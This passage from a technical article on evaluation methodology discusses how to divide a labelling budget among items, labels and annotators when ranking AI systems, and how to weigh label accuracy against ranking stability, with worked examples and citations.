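|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 75.0% | 84% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 84.4% | 78% |
| 5 | 600 | 89.6% | 76% |

The most accurate labels give the least reliable comparison.

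Dorner and Hardt prove that, for a large enough budget, one label per item is more likely to identify the better classifier than any larger odd number of labels per item. Their proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the probability of a rare outcome shrinks as a sample grows. They conjecture that the result holds for every budget, and found no convincing counterexample among nearly five billion combinations of settings. By the rule of thumb above, one label per item would also beat a scheme they suggest might do better, which collects a third label only when the first two disagree. For q = 0.75, that scheme needs 2.375 labels per item on average, so it would have to raise the expected gap by a factor of √2.375, or about 1.54, to match one label per item, but it raises the gap by a factor of only 1.375.

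The theorem assumes that labels are at least as accurate on items where only the better classifier is right as on items where only the worse one is. This can fail if the worse classifier has learned the annotators' mistakes. Suppose only the better classifier is right on 12% of items, where labels are 70% accurate, and only the worse one is right on 10%, where labels are 75% accurate. The better classifier's expected lead is then 0.4 × 0.12 − 0.5 × 0.10 = −0.002, so collecting more items with one label each makes the wrong ranking more likely. With five labels per item, the expected lead becomes +0.0016.

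Majority voting helps less when items vary in difficulty, with annotators nearly always right on some and little better than chance on others. The theorem also assumes that this reduced benefit does not fall mainly on the items where only the worse classifier is right.

Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for evaluators who need each classifier's accuracy, not just the order. In the example above, single labels would give the classifiers scores of about 66% and 65% instead of 82% and 80%. Another exception applies when new items are expensive. For q = 0.75, three labels per item become the better choice once an item costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a label. The theorem covers only two possible labels, and extending it to more is an open problem.

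For human evaluation, the model's most important limitation is that it draws every label independently from a large population, so no annotator's habits affect more than one label. In practice, five people may produce 3,000 labels, and one person's preference will affect hundreds of them. The theorem shows how to divide labels among items, but not how many annotators to hire.

### One translator for every system

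Riley and colleagues gave the same advice, based on ratings of English-to-German and English-to-Chinese translations. Three translators, drawn from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, rated each of the 181 documents. Riley and colleagues compared simulated designs by stable ranking probability, the chance that repeating the evaluation keeps the direction of every significant difference between systems.

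Studies with one rating for each of n documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings for each of n/2 documents, in both languages. When the goal is to score individual translations, each one needs many more ratings. Riley and colleagues cite 2015 work by Graham and colleagues, who put the minimum at 15.

Who rated what mattered even more. Riley and colleagues compared three ways of assigning the work:

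- The same translator rates every system's version of a document.
- Each translator rates equally many outputs from every system, but possibly of different documents.
- There are no restrictions.

The first arrangement produced much more stable rankings than the last, and for German it roughly doubled the stable ranking probability. Balancing the systems without matching the documents also helped a great deal, but generally less.

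Suppose one translator scores identical work 0.5 points worse than another does. If she rates 60% of one system's output and 40% of a rival's, and the other translator rates the rest, her strictness puts the first system 0.1 points behind the rival. In the German data, 10 of the 14 gaps between neighbouring systems were smaller than that. When each translator rates both systems on the same documents, her strictness and the documents' difficulty affect both systems equally, and no extra labels are needed.

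In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) put several systems' translations on the same screen. Professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored each translation from 0 to 100. Showing three translations at a time instead of one cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, because the translators did not have to reread the source each time. The average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20 points to 17.

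Showing more translations per screen barely changed stability. The mean tau-b between rankings from part of the data and the ranking from all of it was 0.802 with one translation, 0.786 with two and 0.813 with three. The main benefit is therefore the time saved, which would be enough to annotate about 45% more segments. Zouhar and colleagues also found that stronger translations had a very small but consistent effect on the scores of others on the same screen, so evaluators should vary which systems appear together.

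Riley and colleagues also tested whether translators should share the work equally. The German studies were more stable when the translators did equal amounts, but the Chinese studies were more stable when a few translators did nearly everything. Riley and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to the translators agreeing about the systems overall even though they disagreed about single documents. Part of that result may be an artefact of the simulation. The Chinese documents came in two groups with three translators each, so if one translator did all the work in each group, two simulated studies would pick the same pair of translators one time in nine and produce identical rankings. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, together with clear guidelines and training.

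Adjusting the scores afterwards can partly compensate for a poor design. Riley and colleagues converted each translator's scores to Z-scores by subtracting that translator's mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which put strict and lenient translators on a common scale. This made rankings substantially more stable when the workload was uneven or the assignments had no restrictions. The gain was usually modest in the recommended design because that design already cancels most of the difference in strictness.

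Converting each annotator's scores to z-scores can also hide real differences between systems. If one annotator labels only system A's outputs and another only system B's, both sets of scores will average zero after the adjustment and the systems will tie. The adjustment is safe only when every annotator sees a similar mix of systems.

All these results come from trained professionals. Riley and colleagues could not test more than three ratings per item or a larger pool of translators, so their data support one rating per item over two but cannot show how much stability would improve with, say, 30 translators.

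### The case for more labels per item

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) recommends far more labels per item than the usual three to five. The researchers simulated the comparison of two models against human responses. Model A's responses followed the same distribution as the humans', and model B's followed that distribution mixed with random noise. For each budget from 100 to 50,000 labels, they varied the number of labels per item from 1 to 500 and calculated a p-value for the difference between the models.

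They scored the models in several ways, including these two:

- **Accuracy** is the share of items on which the model's most common response matches the humans' most common response.
- **Total variation** is the average distance between the model's distribution of responses and the humans'.

The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant difference at one of the noise levels tested, and the number of labels per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

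| Data behind the simulation | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive comments (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

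With accuracy as the metric, one or two labels per item were best in four of the five cases. The exception had 12 possible labels, which Dorner and Hardt's theorem does not cover. So the two groups largely agree when they measure the same thing. Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the work similarly in *Building better AI benchmarks*, saying that more items are generally better for matching the majority vote and more raters are better for capturing the range of opinion.

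To see why, suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic. Model A calls it toxic 70% of the time, and model B, which answers at random 30% of the time, calls it toxic 64% of the time. With enough responses, "toxic" will be the most common answer from both models, so they will score the same on accuracy. Their total variation scores will differ, but detecting this takes enough responses to distinguish 64% from 70%.

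The simulation also makes small numbers of items look safer than they are. At 120 labels per item, a budget of 1,000 labels covers eight comments, and at 240 per item, a budget of 250 covers one tweet. So few items can be enough when noise makes model B worse on every item. Real systems usually do better than their rivals on some items and worse on others, so the result of a test on eight comments would depend heavily on which eight the evaluator picked.

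Another result from Pandita and colleagues weakens the case for many labels per item, even when the range of opinion matters. With a total of 2,500 labels on the toxicity data, the better model scored better on total variation in 86% of simulations with one label per item, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. For accuracy, the figures were 86%, 65% and 23%, although some of that fall may come from ties, which are common when 250 labels per item leave only ten items.

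In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) ran a similar simulation for numerical ratings, based on seven datasets. One metric was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the humans' mean rating. When the difference between the models was medium, 100 ratings per item gave the lowest p-value on six of the seven datasets. They conclude that this metric needs at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items.

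The metric and the way Homan and colleagues made model B worse again explain much of this. For each item, they shifted B's ratings up or down by a random amount, with both directions equally likely. B's average rating therefore stays about the same as A's, and a ranking by average score would show almost no difference however many labels the evaluator bought. B is worse because its ratings differ more from human opinion on individual items. In the toxicity data, ratings of the same comment had a typical standard deviation of about 0.2, so a single rating cannot reveal a shift of at most 0.1, but the mean of 100 ratings, with a standard error of 0.02, often can.

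Homan and colleagues also counted the items on which A came closer to the humans than B. They conclude that, with this metric, more items are better than more ratings per item. Their tables support this only partly. When the models were further apart, the count needed no more ratings per item than mean absolute error on any of the seven datasets, and fewer on five. But at the medium difference, 100 ratings per item were best for both metrics on six of the seven.

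Both studies treat the ratings of different items as independent, as Dorner and Hardt do. Pandita and colleagues' 2026 paper on multi-level annotator modelling records who gave each label. The smallest budgets that showed a significant difference in accuracy were 5,000 labels on DICES, where 40 labels per item were best, and 2,500 on the toxicity data, where one label per item was best.

The two simulations assigned raters differently. In the DICES simulation, every selected rater labelled every selected item, so raising the number of labels per item from one to 40 also raised the number of people from one to 40. In the toxicity simulation, each batch of 20 comments had its own raters, so 2,500 comments with one label each already involved about 125 batches and potentially as many people. The DICES result may therefore be an argument for more annotators, with more labels per item as a side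 effect.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because when Pandita and colleagues drew raters separately for each DICES conversation, 40 labels per item still did best for accuracy, and 100 did best on D3code. *Forest vs Tree* had found one and two labels best for the same datasets. The two studies add noise to the weaker model in different ways, which may account for the contradiction, but neither paper resolves it. The choice of metric explains most of the disagreement between the earlier studies and Dorner and Hardt, but not these later results.

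### Where the error in a score difference comes from

A simple formula separates the effects of items, labels and annotators. Suppose each system's score is its average label, all systems answer the same n inputs, and R annotators share the work equally, each labelling every system's answers to the inputs she receives. If each answer gets k labels, the variance of the difference between two systems' scores is approximately

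2(a/n + b/R + c/(nk)).

The terms have the following meanings:

- a is the variance in a system's quality from item to item, apart from difficulty that all systems share.
- b is the variance between annotators in how much they favour a particular system.
- c is the remaining variance of individual labels, including slips and personal reactions to a particular answer.

The factor of 2 is there because both systems' scores contain these errors. The formula has no term for general strictness because it affects both systems equally and cancels out.

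The formula comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to study the reliability of test scores. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to divide each source of variation by the number of conditions the study averages it over.

This example uses a = 0.04, b = 0.001 and c = 0.16, with 1,000 labels per system. The last column shows the chance of ranking two systems correctly if their true scores differ by 0.03 and the errors are roughly normal.

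| Items (n) | Labels per item (k) | Annotators (R) | Variance of the difference | Chance of the correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.0008 | 86% |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | 0.00112 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 0.0005 | 91% |

The first two designs use the same people and the same number of labels, so b/R and c/(nk) are equal. They differ only in a/n, which is five times as large in the design with 200 items. When the budget is fixed and new items are free, extra labels per item cannot reduce this variance, because nk stays the same and n falls.

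In the first design, the annotators' preferences for particular systems account for half of the variance. Although b is by far the smallest of the three numbers, the formula divides it by only 5 and the others by 1,000. Buying more labels from the same five people therefore soon stops helping much, and even 10,000 labels per system would reduce the variance only to 0.00044. Fifty annotators could achieve the same variance with 1,000 labels per system, 20 from each annotator.

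The formula also explains much of the conflicting advice. In Dorner and Hardt's model, b is zero, so only the number of items and the number of labels matter. In the DICES simulation, every rater labels every item, so R equals k and extra labels per item also reduce b/R. With the numbers above and 1,000 labels per system, the best design of this kind has five annotators label the same 200 items. One annotator labelling 1,000 items would give a variance of 0.0024, more than twice that of the five-annotator design. Dividing 1,000 items among the same five people would give a lower variance than either. The formula does not apply to metrics such as total variation, because they are not averages of labels.

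Subsampling annotators to measure stability holds the items fixed, so the variance no longer includes a/n. The first two designs then have the same variance, 0.00072, and the third has 0.00042. If a ranking is unstable under that test, adding items helps only by adding labels, while adding annotators also reduces b/R. If a ranking changes with the choice of items, more items are needed.

### Running a pilot

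An evaluator can estimate a, b and c from a small pilot in which every annotator labels every system's answer to every input. The evaluator can then put different values of n, k and R into the formula to see which design meets the target. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes this procedure, called a decision study, for evaluations that use language models as raters.

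*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) applied it to human ratings. Three fluent Bangla speakers used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how well eight language models had summarised the emotion of 290 sentences in emojis. All three rated every model on every sentence, for a total of 6,960 ratings.

Their analysis of variance gives a mean square of 20.25 for the interaction between systems and annotators and 0.64 for the residual. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by the number of sentences gives b:

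b = (20.25 − 0.64) / 290 = 0.068.

With three annotators, this alone gives the difference between two systems a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.068/3), or 0.21 points. The best and worst of the eight systems were only 0.34 points apart. The contribution from individual labels, c/(nk), is about 0.64/870, roughly a thirtieth of b/R, so more ratings from these three people would hardly have helped. The ranking was correspondingly unstable. Leaving out one annotator changed the winner in two of the three cases, and one system could finish first or last depending on which annotator was left out.

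Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 annotators for the same 290 sentences, and that with three annotators no number of sentences would be enough. The figure of 27 is probably too low. The systems' average scores varied less than expected from the annotators' preferences alone (a mean square of 11.85 against 20.25), so the usual estimate of the real variance between systems would be zero. There may be no differences to find, so the pilot cannot show how many annotators would be enough. Any estimate of b from three annotators is also very rough, as Sadab and Sakhawat acknowledge.

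The speech study in Indian languages, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, shows the opposite. With 200 raters, adding sentences made the scores more precise but improved the stability of the ranking only slightly, because the rankings already agreed closely with the full ranking.

New annotators cost money to recruit and train, which limits how far an evaluator should go. Suppose each one costs as much as t labels per system. With one label per item, the formula is smallest when each annotator labels about

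√(t(a + c)/b)

answers from each system. For t = 10 and the earlier values of a, b and c, that is about 45 answers. A budget worth 1,000 labels per system would then pay for about 18 annotators, and the variance would be 0.0006.

When items are expensive, it makes sense to collect more labels for each one. If a new item costs as much as u labels, perhaps because a specialist has to write the question, the best number of labels per item is about √(cu/a). With the same values, that is two when an item costs as much as one label and four when it costs as much as four. The extra labels should come from different people where possible.

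Spreading a fixed number of labels over more people can also hurt methods that estimate each person's reliability. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that adding language-model judges improved the ranking when there were many comparisons in total, but could make it less accurate when there were few, because each judge supplied too little data. Dawid–Skene would have the same problem with human annotators who each gave only a few labels.

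With one label per item, Dawid–Skene can't be used because it needs overlapping labels, and majority vote and vote share have nothing to combine. Single labels also don't show which items are close, and dropping an annotator means dropping all her items. Dorner and Hardt themselves recommend collecting several labels for a small initial sample, to find out how people disagree and to improve the instructions.

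A compromise is to give most items one label and a random few several. With 20 annotators and 1,000 labels per system, an evaluator could collect five labels for each of 50 items and one for each of another 750. If every item counts equally, the variance rises from 0.0005 to about 0.00058. The 50 items provide 250 overlapping labels per system, about 12 from each annotator. These are enough to measure overall disagreement, but too few to estimate each annotator's error rates reliably.

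## Choosing a method and reporting the ranking when the criteria disagree

An evaluator may have to choose between a method that produces more accurate labels and one that produces a more stable ranking. The main objection to choosing by stability is that a stable ranking can be wrong, for example because the annotators share a bias.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide the error of an estimate into two parts. Bias is the part that would return in every repeat of the study, and variance measures how much the result changes from one repeat to the next. For two systems,

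measured gap = g + δ + ε,

where g is the true gap, δ is the bias common to every panel from the same pool of annotators, and ε is an error that varies with the panel and has a standard deviation of σ. The mean squared error is δ² + σ². Subsampling annotators gives information about σ but none about δ, because every subset has the same bias.

If ε follows a normal distribution and g is positive, a panel puts the systems in the right order with probability p = Φ((g + δ)/σ). Two independent panels agree on the order, right or wrong, with probability p² + (1 − p)². The table uses a true gap of 0.03.

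| | Unbiased method | Biased method |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (δ) | 0 | −0.06 |
| Standard deviation between panels (σ) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance of the correct order | 84% | 0.1% |
| Chance that two panels agree | 73% | 99.7% |

An evaluator who looked only at stability would choose the biased method. Halving σ would raise the unbiased method's chance of giving the correct order to 98%, but it would make the biased method even more likely to give the wrong order.

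Riley and colleagues list this risk among the limitations of their study: reducing a ranking's variance could bias it away from the unknown true ranking. Bonagiri and colleagues give a similar warning in STABLEVAL's impact statement. An easy way to make this mistake is to drop the annotators who disagree with the rest, which usually makes the ranking steadier whether or not those annotators were wrong.

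Annotators share biases that favour particular systems. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. A system with a confident tone would therefore gain an advantage that adding workers from the same pool could not remove.

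A different pool of raters may reveal such a bias. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated translations from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly translation contest. For Chinese to English, the contest's crowdworkers had ranked a human translation last of nine entries. Professional translators ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation. Two separate groups of six professionals ranked the ten entries identically except for one tie, even though one group marked errors and the other gave scores from 0 to 6.

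The contest used a different rating method, which could account for some of the change. But Freitag and colleagues also had crowdworkers use the 0-to-6 scale, and these workers put only 27 of the 45 pairs in the same order as the professionals who marked errors. The crowdworkers' average scores for the ten entries were all within 0.28 points of each other, so chance may explain part of the disagreement. Freitag and colleagues did not measure how stable the crowdworkers' rankings were.

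Readers have no good reason to trust a ranking that changes whenever a few annotators leave, even if it happens to be right. A stable ranking can still be wrong, so the evaluator also needs evidence from outside the annotator pool, such as trusted labels or annotators with different training.

Trusted labels for every system allow a direct test for biases that favour some systems over others, but a small sample can reveal only large biases and can't rule out smaller ones. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compares an automated judge's scores with four people's ratings of 168 images from eight experimental conditions. The judge's bias did not differ detectably between the conditions (p = 0.95). But with only 21 images per condition, the test would have missed differences smaller than about 0.45 points, and several of the effects under study were smaller than that.

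### When people reasonably disagree

Calling a label biased assumes that a correct label exists. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) argues that many subjective tasks, such as identifying hate speech, have no single right answer, and that majority vote can leave minority views out of the data. For these tasks, label accuracy means agreement with a chosen reference, such as the majority of crowdworkers or a panel of experts. The measured accuracy depends on the reference, so choosing one means deciding whose judgement counts as correct.

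Suppose ten people judge 100 jokes from each of two chatbots, J and K. All ten accept 60 of J's jokes and reject the other 40. All ten accept 43 of K's jokes and reject 37. K's remaining 20 jokes mock a group that two of the ten people belong to. Those two reject them, and the other eight accept them.

| Method | J | K | Ranked first | Subsets of five people with the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
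| Majority vote | 0.60 | 0.63 | K | 100% |
| Dawid–Skene, started from majority vote | 0.60 | 0.63 | K | 100% |
| Vote share | 0.60 | 0.59 | J | 78% |

J leads by 0.60 to 0.43 on the two people's own labels. Dawid–Skene treats their disagreement as error and estimates that they wrongly reject 16% of acceptable jokes. Posterior expected credit gives nearly the same scores because the model's probabilities for the 20 jokes are all close to 0 or 1. The two methods with perfectly stable rankings are the ones that ignore the minority's view.

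Chatbot K is the right choice if the goal is to find the chatbot most people consider acceptable, but J is the right choice for a company that wants to avoid insulting any group. The evaluator has to choose between these goals first, because the aggregation method can't be used to determine which goal matters. Weighting annotators by reliability makes this choice easy to overlook.

Real rankings also vary between groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares language models' overall ranks with their ranks among different groups of people. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. A single leaderboard would not show these differences, though some of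 them will be noise because each group's ranking comes from fewer people.

An evaluator can protect minority views by changing how much each item or annotator counts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests giving more weight to items that even one annotator flags as problematic, or to annotators from minority groups. Choosing these weights is a value judgement, but readers can at least see them.

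It also helps to look at the annotators whom the merged labels represent worst. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) does this for models that predict labels. On one dataset with high disagreement, the worst-represented tenth of annotators disagreed with the model's single label every time. For a ranking, the evaluator can rank the systems once for each annotator, using only that person's labels, then check whether the annotators whose rankings differ from the merged one have something in common. In the jokes example, this would separate the two people from the other eight.

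### When one person would accept several ratings

A single rater can also consider more than one rating reasonable, for example because the instructions are vague. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "rating indeterminacy". Many studies make the rater choose one rating anyway (forced choice). The alternative is to ask for every rating that could reasonably apply (a response set).

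Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information that adding more raters can't restore. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic. Perhaps 60% are sure it is toxic and 40% are sure it isn't. Or perhaps 30% are sure it is, 10% are sure it isn't, and 60% find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. The votes are the same, but in the second case 90% of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, one can recover the response sets (the answers each rater finds reasonable) from forced choices only if the task has an option for every case, such as a "maybe" for raters who find both answers reasonable.

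The study compared forced-choice ratings with response sets as a basis for choosing an automated judge, a language model that rates other systems' outputs in place of people. The judges were therefore the systems being ranked, which is normally done by how well they agree with human ratings. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version of the study with eight judges, Mistral Small ranked first at judging toxicity when measured against response sets but seventh when measured against forced choices.

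These results depend partly on assumptions. Guerdan and colleagues had people's forced choices but not their response sets, so they constructed the sets by varying the probability that someone who chose one answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the other. They took the range of probabilities from the language models' answers, and people may behave differently. When the assumed probability was below roughly 0.2 to 0.3, one forced-choice measure that compares the whole distribution of ratings did almost as well as response sets.

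The first recommendation is to tell raters what to do when several answers seem right. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can ask for response sets, or collect both single answers and response sets for a small sample and use them to adjust the rest. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets. An evaluator should take these steps before choosing an aggregation method, because no method can separate uncertain votes from confident ones if the question didn't let raters express the difference.

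### Choosing by purpose

The right criterion depends on what people will do with the results.

| Purpose | Criterion that decides | Check that can veto |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing an answer key | Label accuracy on a random sample of trusted labels | Whether the label errors favour some systems |
| Picking the best system | How reliably the leader beats the runner-up | Trusted labels for the top two systems |
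| Ordering the whole field | Ranking accuracy if there is a trusted ranking, otherwise the stability of each pair's order | A ranking from a different pool of annotators |
| Estimating an absolute score | Score error against trusted labels | How much the score changes with the panel |

An answer key needs accurate labels because its users will rely on individual items, perhaps to train a model. A stable leaderboard is no evidence that those labels are right. Jha examined the MultiPref comparisons on which the experts agreed among themselves and the crowdworkers did too. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these comparisons, although their rankings of the six models were identical. Three automated judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about four to seven percentage points, so a judge's rate of "agreement with humans" depends on which humans supplied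 the key. Where people reasonably disagree, it is better to release the share of votes for each label.

When the goal is to pick the best system, trusted labels are most useful on the top two, since a mistake about fifth and sixth place wouldn't change the choice. If the evaluator still can't separate the top two with those labels, the two systems are probably close enough in quality to choose by price or speed.

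Ranking all the systems is harder because any close pair could be put in the wrong order. Trusted rankings are also rare, so the evaluator usually has to rely on stability, which makes the check against a second pool of workers especially important. The second pool should differ from the first in some way that could affect the labels, such as training or age, because another group recruited in the same way would probably have the same bias.

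Absolute scores require more accurate labels than rankings do, because a bias common to all systems cancels out only when the systems are compared. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowdworkers rated the empathy of messages higher than experts did. If they overrated every system equally, the ranking would still be right, but too many systems would pass a minimum standard. Riley and colleagues say that their advice on study design applies only to rankings, not to measuring the quality of a single system.

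### Better labels or a steadier ranking

Suppose a team wants to know whether chatbot X or chatbot Y is better. It has 1,000 answers from each and 20 annotators. Method A weights the annotators by their accuracy on a separate set of trusted labels, and relies heavily on three who check facts. Method B takes a majority vote. Experts label 200 random answers from each chatbot, none of which were used to set method A's weights.

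| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the experts' | 88% | 84% |
| Random half-panels with the same order as the full panel | 80% | 97% |
| X's score minus Y's score | −0.06 | +0.05 |

The two methods rank different systems first. Method A produces more accurate labels and method B produces a more stable ranking, but neither fact shows which ranking is right. Method B's ranking could be stable because the method averages out individual annotators' mistakes, or because most of the annotators share a preference for X.

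The team can distinguish between these explanations by using the experts' labels to break down each method's errors by system. For each system, the team counts the answers a method wrongly accepted, subtracts the number it wrongly rejected, and divides by 200.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| X: wrongly accepted, wrongly rejected | 12, 12 | 30, 6 |
| Y: wrongly accepted, wrongly rejected | 13, 11 | 14, 14 |
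| Overestimate of X's score | 0 | 0.12 |
| Overestimate of Y's score | 0.01 | 0 |
| Corrected gap, X minus Y | −0.05 | −0.07 |

Method B overrates X by 0.12 and does not overrate Y. That difference has a standard error of about 0.04, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With the difference removed, method B puts Y first, as method A does. Method B's ranking was stable because the annotators' preference for X appeared in nearly every half-panel. Method A's ranking changed more often because some half-panels lacked the annotators who check facts.

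The team should choose method A, but its ranking isn't settled. Y's corrected lead is less than two standard errors under either method, and the order depends on three people. More expert labels would help with the first problem, and more annotators who check facts would help with the second.

If method B had instead wrongly accepted 16 of each system's answers and wrongly rejected another 16, its labels would still be 84% accurate, but there would be no sign that it favoured X. Its stability would then more likely be a real gain, and the team would have a reason to prefer it for the ranking. But the standard error would still be 0.04, almost as large as X's lead of 0.05. Halving the standard error would take 800 expert labels per system instead of 200.

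The team can compare the accuracy of the two methods' labels more cheaply by having the experts label only the answers on which the methods disagree. If the methods disagree on 15% of answers, 300 expert labels would cover all of them and show exactly which method's labels match the experts' more often. To learn which method's gap between X and Y is closer to the experts', the team would also need expert labels for a random sample of the remaining answers, because both methods can make the same mistakes there, and those mistakes may favour one system.

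Without experts, the team could recruit a second panel from a different pool and apply method B again. If X lost its lead, the first result would look like a preference shared by the first panel. If X kept its lead, the result would be more credible, but both pools might still like the same confident tone. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, warns that annotators can all agree on a judgement and be mistaken, and that vague instructions can lead them to judge something slightly different from what the evaluator intended.

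### What to report

A reader should be able to recompute the ranking and see which parts of it are uncertain. The report should include:

- **The raw labels**, with a code for each annotator, item and system. Jha could not use HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, because it contains only merged scores and does not identify the annotators.
- **The annotators and their instructions**, including how the evaluator recruited them and what training they had.
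- **Rankings under at least two methods**, such as majority vote and posterior expected credit, with the rules for split votes and missing labels. Jha tried five ways of handling split votes. Under four of them experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models identically, but under the fifth Kendall's tau fell to 0.47.
- **Stability with its uncertainty**, including the subset size, the number of subsets and how often each pair of neighbouring systems changed places.
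- **The number of close items** for each neighbouring pair, and the fewest label changes that would reverse their order.
- **Any check against trusted labels**, with the errors listed separately for each system.
- **Ties** wherever the order is unresolved.

An evaluator can treat two systems as tied unless the same one leads in at least 95% of random half-panels under both methods. The evaluator should also call a tie if they find a bias in favour of one system and correcting for it could reverse the order.

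Ties of this kind don't always divide the systems into separate groups, because the first system may tie with the second and the second with the third even though the first clearly beats the third. Giving each system a range of possible ranks avoids this problem. On MT-Bench, where the order of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo depends on how much credit a tied vote gives, both would be listed as "1–2".
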